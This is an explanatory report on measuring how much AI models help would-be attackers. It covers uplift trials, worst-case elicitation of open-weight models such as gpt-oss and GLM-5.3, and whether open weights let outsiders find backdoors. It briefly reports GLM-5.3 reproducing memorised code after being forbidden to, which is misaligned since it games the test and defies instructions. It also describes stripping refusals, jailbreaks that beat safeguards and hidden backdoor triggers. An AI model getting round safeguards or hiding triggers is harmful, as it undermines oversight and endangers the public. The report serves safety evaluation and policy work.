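The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions, so a few individuals could have affected the results a good deal. Some participants had also tested language models before, which probably made them better at using one than an ordinary novice. Everybody knew whether they had a model, and a few people found some of the questions online. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the gain, because it is so large, but its size is less certain than the figure of 4.16 times suggests.

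### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including several of the same ones. They differed mainly in what people had to do with the advice. In a written test, a novice who submits a correct answer gets full marks without having to understand it. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get more help. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing estimates of uplift from such different kinds of study.

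High test scores can overstate practical help. o3 already outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions when Active Site's participants began using it, but those participants completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine.

The computer-based study shows the opposite error, because people can use a capable model and still fail to get its best work. If motivated novices with hours to spend reached only about half of the best model's score on some tests, a hobbyist who asks a few questions could get even less out of a model. Disappointing replies on a forum are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

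Small gains at each step can also compound into a large overall gain. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60 percent, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 8 percent, but a trial of Active Site's size would probably be too small to detect the increase. However, a single step that the model can't help with, such as obtaining a restricted material, can keep the overall chance close to zero.

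The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results from its own laboratory studies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with a model as with only the internet. It also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. The fivefold figure is for writing plans, so it fits the large gains on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks. The claim about laboratory work is harder to reconcile with Active Site's main result, although novices can succeed with a model's help and still do no better than a comparison group.

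### Later trials and the question of experts

A later trial on computer hacking found a pattern similar to Active Site's. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to the models did not clearly improve people's ability to complete whole attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest attack, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher for those with models than for those without. Among people with technical backgrounds, it was 5 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance.

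The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because it gave people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Half of the participants with models ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those needed at least three further attempts to get an answer. The result therefore depends on how often the models refused as well as on what they could do. Models have improved a good deal at hacking since the trial, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

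Experts could be a greater concern than novices because they already have the manual skills. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans for difficult and dangerous projects with its models than with only the internet, although even the best plans weren't fully workable. The trial tested planning, and there appears to be no published trial of how much a model helps experienced biologists with the physical work of a dangerous project.

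In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), a co-author of the Active Site trial called for researchers to start piloting such studies now. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

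The post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial found a serious risk, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. The post acknowledges that this doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. Open weights are the clearest example, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

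## Measuring the most an open model can be made to do

When a company runs a model on its own servers, people use the same version that it tested. With open weights, other people can remove the model's refusals, train it further in some subject or connect it to tools. Judging how much harm a release could do therefore requires worst-case evaluation, which means estimating the most that other people could make the model do.

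Let C(m) be how well a version m of the model does a dangerous task, and let M(B) be all the versions that a person with budget B could make from the download. The quantity of interest is

C_max(B) = the largest C(m) among the versions in M(B).

The downloaded model is just one member of M(B), so testing it can give only a lower bound on C_max.

Getting closer to the most a model can do takes elicitation, the work of bringing out its best performance. A person who just types a question and reads the reply does none of this work. Even tests on harmless subjects need some elicitation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on high-school competition mathematics. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

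Further training can make a much bigger difference. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model, and all the improvement came from later training, according to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model. The new version more than doubled the old one's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than the company had expected. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Few outsiders have the resources to train a model as Z.ai did, but nobody could have predicted the August result by chatting with GLM-5.2 in June.

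### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training system, they made one version that almost never refused requests and trained others to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

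The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats.

One of the biology tests consists of open-ended questions about biological threats. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts. A volunteer who asked the release version the same questions would have seen only refusals and recorded it as completely safe on this test.

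The altered model did less well on other tests. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio ran four more tests and found the altered model and o3 about equal on average, with gpt-oss 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. In cybersecurity, the altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High.

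Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI gave these findings as part of its reason for releasing the model.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same training. Those models could probably be made to do more than the study suggests, which would mean that gpt-oss added less.

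But being no better than o3 is only partly reassuring, because o3 outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off, which it can't do with gpt-oss. Comparing each release with the models already available can also miss a large increase in capability that builds up through many small ones. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests partly make up for that.

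The study also tested a precaution that a developer might have wrongly assumed had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way.

### The safety gap

Most developers of open models had not published anything comparable. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit FAR.AI found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured what their models could do without safeguards. They released free software for comparing models with and without them.

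They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

E = a × c,

where a is its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and c is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them. (The formula resembles the hobbyist ranking that multiplies a model's knowledge scores by its willingness, but here the researchers calculate it twice, before and after the change.)

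In two families of models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, the gap widened as the models got larger. The gap can widen because larger models are more accurate, even if their safeguards are no weaker. If accuracy stays the same when the safeguards are removed, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. Suppose compliance rises from 10 to 90 percent in two models, and the small one can answer 40 percent of the questions correctly and the large one 80 percent. The gap is then 32 percentage points for the small model and 64 for the large one.

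A good refusal record therefore becomes less informative as models improve. Two open models that both refuse nearly everything look equally safe to someone testing them with prompts, but the more knowledgeable one could be made far more dangerous.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe E as a limited proxy. A direct measurement would need realistic, high-risk questions with answers from experts, but the researchers knew of no such test and warned that publishing one could be a serious security risk. E uses harmless questions to measure accuracy and different, dangerous ones to measure compliance, so it can't show whether the model's answers to the dangerous questions are any good. Guessing also inflates E. With four choices per question, a model that knows nothing and complies with everything would score 25 percent.

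### Government tests of hacking ability

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done this since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

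The institute used 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that require ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

A harder exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it.

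Volunteers could afford these runs, since at advertised prices one attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they don't have the network, which experts built, or staff who can work out why a model stalled. Even the institute couldn't always tell whether a model lacked the hacking skill to continue or had lost track of a long task.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. On average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a test built around a multi-step cyberattack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

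Repeating the exercise mattered because, if the true success rate is one in ten, someone who ran it only three times would have a 73 percent chance of seeing no complete attack. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a success there doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-defended company.

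The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

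For this comparison, the testers used versions of American models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Volunteers can't get these versions. If volunteers ran the same test on the public ones, they would partly be measuring how often the American models refuse, and an open model could look stronger than it is.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows other advantages. The centre ran the model on its own servers with data-centre processors, and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It also had private tests. In one, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing an exploit and stated no such purpose. A hobbyist who tested the safeguards only with obviously criminal requests would have overestimated them.

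These evaluations still do not measure the worst case. UK AISI did not try to bring out the open models' best performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss went further than either, with the advantage of the company's own training system.

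GLM-5.3 has since overtaken the models in both reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, close to the British estimate for its predecessor.

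### What public hazard tests can show

Hobbyists can argue that they don't need a government laboratory, because many tests of hazardous knowledge and hacking are free to download. One of these, in the Safety Gap Toolkit, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Running such a test is far better than chatting with a model, because the questions are always the same and nobody has to judge the answers by eye.

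Public tests are most useful when a model does badly. Wallace and colleagues point out that a poor result on their hacking exercises is strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, but a good result doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A hobbyist could likewise use a public test to show that a small model knows very little virology. Such a conclusion applies only to the version tested and the effort put into testing it, and more training can quickly change the result, as it did with GLM-5.3.

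For the largest models, many public tests no longer tell anyone much. CAISI's scores for five models, in percent, show the problem:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
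| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws, public) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores half a point above Claude Opus 4.8 on the science test, well within the margin of error, but 19 points below it on PortBench, about three times the standard error of the difference. A test is saturated when the leading models score near the top and the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. A saturated hazard test can't show whether a new model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the last one.

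ExploitBench is public and still separates the models well because it is harder, so publication isn't the only cause. But a model may have trained on published questions and solutions, in which case its score partly measures memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so.

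Irregular's own attack scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to plan an attack in several stages, which a quiz about hacking cannot test. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Developers' own reports are open to the same doubt. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on.

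Secrecy is even more important for hazard tests, because the answer key to a realistic question about a weapon would help someone build one. For this reason, Dombrowski and colleagues published their dangerous requests without answers. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, and they measure only how readily and in how much detail a model answers, not whether the answers are correct. Volunteers could create their own secret test, but they would need experts to write and grade the questions, and a way to keep them from leaking.

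Secrecy means outsiders have to trust the tester. This matters when results conflict, as they did for GLM-5.2. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI rated it significantly less capable than the strongest ones. The firms used different tests from CAISI's, so both findings could be right. Outsiders can still check part of CAISI's verdict, because GLM-5.2 also trailed on ExploitBench, which anyone can run.

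Outsiders can also comment on methods without seeing the questions. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

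## The claim that open weights let anyone check safety

Supporters of open weights have argued for years that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine the models. Some mean only that researchers need access to a model to study it. Others come close to treating public release itself as a safety check.

### What the advocates have written

An early example is Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose 1,821 signatories include Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They also acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models.

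Meta's position on open weights has shifted. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source is safer, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with its Muse Glimmer model and published an essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*.

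Zuckerberg's essay contains the boldest version of the argument. He expects billions of people to have personal AI agents, and writes that once people are "using and scrutinizing" them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He reasons that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent that acts against them, so mass adoption would show that the agents deserve trust. He was writing about both open and closed agents, but crowd testing relies on the same inference, that an agent behaves well if many people use it without complaint. A sleeper agent would pass this test, because it serves its users well until the trigger appears.

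The technology industry made a more cautious case in a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI, Arena and CrowdStrike. They wrote that open-weight models "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior", find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They compared this with open-source software and added that AI safety "may depend" on more people being able to test models.

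The most detailed arguments are in submissions from 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that was studying whether to restrict open weights. Hugging Face (2024) explained which tests need the weights and which need more. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI argued that open models let people study a model's internal behaviour and examine the training data for signs of danger. People can examine the training data only if the developer publishes it, which most developers of open-weight models don't do.

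### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest version of the claim, that open weights make independent research possible, is true. Hugging Face points out that tests for memorised private data, covert bias and leaked exam questions often need information that a company's online service doesn't reliably provide. Developing a new test also takes many repeated runs, which are cheaper on a local copy. Hugging Face developed its own tests for bias in image generators on local copies before applying them to commercial products.

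Results from a company's service can also be hard to interpret because the company may rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. Much of the research on hidden behaviour, including AuditBench and the study of secret loyalties, used downloadable Qwen or Llama models.

The strong claim is that a publicly released model has, in effect, undergone a safety check, or soon will. It holds only if all of these are true:

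- Outsiders receive what the check requires.
- Somebody competent carries it out.
- The check would reveal the fault.
- The finding leads to action in time to prevent harm.

The chance that release prevents a given harm is the product of the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If each were 80 percent, the overall chance would be about 41 percent. If any one is close to zero, the overall chance is too. A crowd that is excellent at catching inflated benchmark scores can therefore be almost useless for finding a secret trigger.

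### What outsiders receive

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only query a model miss a great deal, and that access to the weights lets them mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. This supports the advocates of open weights. But the paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. An open-weight release may include almost none of these.

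NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), called access to the weights "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models" but not enough on its own for more exhaustive testing. It listed weights, data and source code as critical to holding developers accountable.

People can download and alter the recent model Muse Glimmer, for example, but they don't get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Someone who suspects that poisoned documents got into the training data can't look for them.

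People also need equipment and skill to use a model they have downloaded. Hugging Face distinguishes between models that are available and models that are accessible. Kimi K3 is available to anyone with an internet connection, but very few people can use it.

Checks for dangerous capabilities need even more. Open weights help with a study of uplift because the organisers can remove refusals and keep the model fixed throughout, but the organisers still need participants, expert graders and a comparison group.

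### Who looks

Advocates can reply that it takes only one competent person. Suppose n people could search a model properly, and each does so independently with probability q. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − q)^n.

With 1,000 such people and q at half a percent, the chance that nobody looks is under 1 percent. But q probably falls as n grows, because a proper search takes days of unpaid work and each specialist can reasonably assume that somebody else has done it. If q falls to 1/n, the chance that nobody looks stays at about 37 percent, whether the pool has a hundred people or a million.

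The real figures are unknown. Attention surely concentrates on famous releases, some of which government institutes now test, and the millions of other models on Hugging Face get far less. There also appears to be no shared record of who has searched which model, how they did it and what they found, so a hobbyist who finds no warnings about a model can't tell whether anyone has checked it.

### The xz backdoor

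Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July letter both appeal to the record of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. That record is good, and much of the internet runs on such code. The closest parallel to a backdoored model is public code in which somebody hid a backdoor. The best-known case came to light in March 2024.

XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, while accounts that appear to have been fake pressed the maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan put a backdoor into a new version. The backdoor let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on an affected computer through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to computers remotely.

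Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins on a development version of Linux were using a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. He traced both to the compression library and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Most production systems had not yet installed the affected versions, and the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux went back to an older version within hours.

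This was a success for openness. The backdoor lasted about five weeks, and someone outside the project could trace it because he had the code. With a closed product, he might only have been able to report slow logins to the manufacturer.

But nobody reviewing the code had caught the backdoor, although most of it was in the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the program. Patrakov (2024) reposted the links to those files after GitHub disabled the repository. Freund found that the part that activated them was only in the packaged archives that distributors download, so the code people could read in the repository was not exactly the same as the code they were running.

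Ordinary use would not have exposed what the backdoor did either, because nobody without the secret key could trigger it, however many times they logged in. In this respect it resembled the signature-based triggers in the mathematical proofs. Freund was able to find the backdoor because it had side effects.

A backdoor in a language model might not have such effects. Hidden code slows a program by giving it extra work. A language model does practically the same arithmetic for each token whether or not someone has trained a backdoor into it, so a tester would notice no delay. They might still see other symptoms, such as a strange command or an unusual reply, but often only once the trigger is present.

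The larger difference is that a suspected model is harder to investigate. Freund could work through the attacker's series of scripts, which were scrambled but still written in known programming languages, and compare the packaged archive with the repository. Someone who suspects a model has billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a condition, and usually has no source to compare them with.

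The closest equivalent of a program's source code is the training data together with the training code. Rebuilding a program from its source takes minutes or hours. Retraining a large model would cost millions of dollars and generally wouldn't reproduce the same weights exactly, so a mismatch would prove little. Weights are more like a compiled program, the version that runs on a computer, but they are harder to read, since specialists can translate compiled programs back into readable instructions. Withers (2024) similarly argues in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open-weight models have some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

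Specialists have recovered some backdoor triggers from weights, though no method finds them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a longstanding critic of the race to build more powerful AI, argued in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that nobody has a reliable way to rule out unexpected capabilities after training. This is equally true of closed models, but their developers can still withdraw them.

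### After somebody finds a fault

Zuckerberg credits the security of open-source software partly to how easily people can upgrade it. The xz case supports this, though imperfectly. People running ordinary, regularly updated systems were safe long before August 2025, but that month, more than a year after the fix, a security company found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made Linux packages on a popular download site. Debian, which had made some of them, left them up as historical records.

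Open weights have no comparable update system. The developer can publish a corrected model but cannot find or replace the old copies. The NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The July letter's signatories acknowledged that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

Hugging Face offered a partial answer, arguing that a site that hosts models can make a bad one much harder to get by attaching warnings, limiting who may download it, steering people to safer models or removing it. It also argued that a company may be slow to withdraw a closed model built into a popular product. Both points are fair, though Hugging Face runs the largest model-hosting site and so has an interest in making them.

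How much a warning helps depends on who has a reason to act on it. Users of a model with a backdoor are the potential victims, and most would delete the model once they knew about the backdoor. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, the people who would misuse it have a reason to keep their copies, and others like them might even learn from a public finding which model to look for.

Announcing a backdoor is also risky, because once researchers publish the trigger, anyone can use it against people who don't know about it yet. Software developers have the same problem with security flaws, so they usually prepare a fix before announcing the flaw. With open weights, the only complete fix may be to stop using the model.

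Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples emerge in biology, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that for its next release, but the change would come too late for copies of the last one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Casper and another group of colleagues listed 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to monitoring what happens to models after release. They welcomed the research that open weights allow, but concluded that making these models safe will also require openness about methods and evaluations.

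### What users of closed models can check

People who use a closed model can check even less. They can't scan its weights, compare it with an earlier version or confirm that it is the same model they used yesterday. If an employee or an intruder planted a backdoor before release, outsiders could look for it only by prompting the model. The July letter's signatories are right that attackers can breach closed models and that such models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A backdoor in a model that one company serves to hundreds of millions of people could also do harm on a scale few open models could match.

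Opening the weights wouldn't prevent such a compromise. The same employee could plant the same backdoor in a model before the company published it, and the public would download the compromised model. A specialist would be more likely to find the backdoor if the weights were open, but the company couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Once a closed developer knows about a fault, it can correct the model for all its users at once, watch for attempts at misuse and cut off the people responsible. It can also show selected auditors material that no open-weight release includes. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey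 Hinton, setting conditions for the arrangement. These evaluators could study training records that nobody who downloads Qwen has. Everybody else would have to trust them, and trust the company not to withhold anything from the evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter a few days after it appeared. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on them. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that wide access to powerful capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that attackers with a capable model might produce a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to prepare. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

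Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as do many of the letter's signatories. But Amodei's proposal would cover Anthropic's own products, and it separates whether the public can download a model from whether anyone has tested it properly, two questions people often confuse. A developer could have an open model thoroughly audited before publishing it, or keep a model closed and never let an outsider examine it.

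### What would support a stronger claim

Publishing training data would help most with detecting poisoning. Finding 250 bad documents among billions would still be hard, but outsiders currently can't search the data at all. Hugging Face points to BigScience, an open project that built a public search tool for its training data. It also acknowledges that publishing data raises privacy and copyright problems, and suggests controlled access where full release isn't possible. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary shows roughly where the text came from, which helps copyright holders but wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned pages.

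Intermediate versions saved during training would also help auditors. Comparing weights works badly on a company's original release because there is no earlier version to compare it with. With a series of saved versions, an auditor could narrow down when a suspicious behaviour appeared and then examine the data from that stage. The Allen Institute for AI showed that a developer can publish all this when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with training data, code and intermediate versions, although the largest model in the family has only 32 billion weights.

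A dishonest developer could publish altered versions, so the record would be more convincing if an outsider received each file during training. Zuckerberg proposes something similar in his essay, where he says leading laboratories should give the US government intermediate versions of new models before training is finished. He mainly wants to let the government strengthen critical computer systems early, and he doesn't propose giving the files to independent researchers. But if companies adopted the idea, the government would have dated copies to compare with the published versions.

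Users also need to know where a model came from. A developer can cryptographically sign a file to show that nobody has changed it since, and could do the same for a record of the base model, data and training steps. This would make it harder to pass off a tampered copy as the original. A signed record would also have given people a specific claim to test for Rio 3.5, the Brazilian model that turned out to be a blend of two others. But a signature can't show that the signer is honest, and Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in xz, had permission to publish its releases.

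Paying for audits would address the problem of everyone assuming that somebody else has checked the model. In 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures, and compel them if appropriate. It found too little evidence at the time to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. Under Meta's new arrangement, its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This gives somebody other than the chief executive a say, but having directors review a company's own evidence is not the same as having specialists test the model themselves.

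Testers also need legal protection. Companies trying to prevent misuse of their services sometimes block researchers acting in good faith, and Hugging Face cites calls for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish responsible testing. People who run open weights on their own computers don't need an account that a company could suspend, but they may still worry about licence terms, or about the legal consequences of asking a model for dangerous information and publishing what they find.

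In the July 2026 letter, the signatories asked policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers and for investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also asked them not to restrict open models prematurely. They did not ask for developers to publish their training data, for independent audits before release, or for legal protection for testers.
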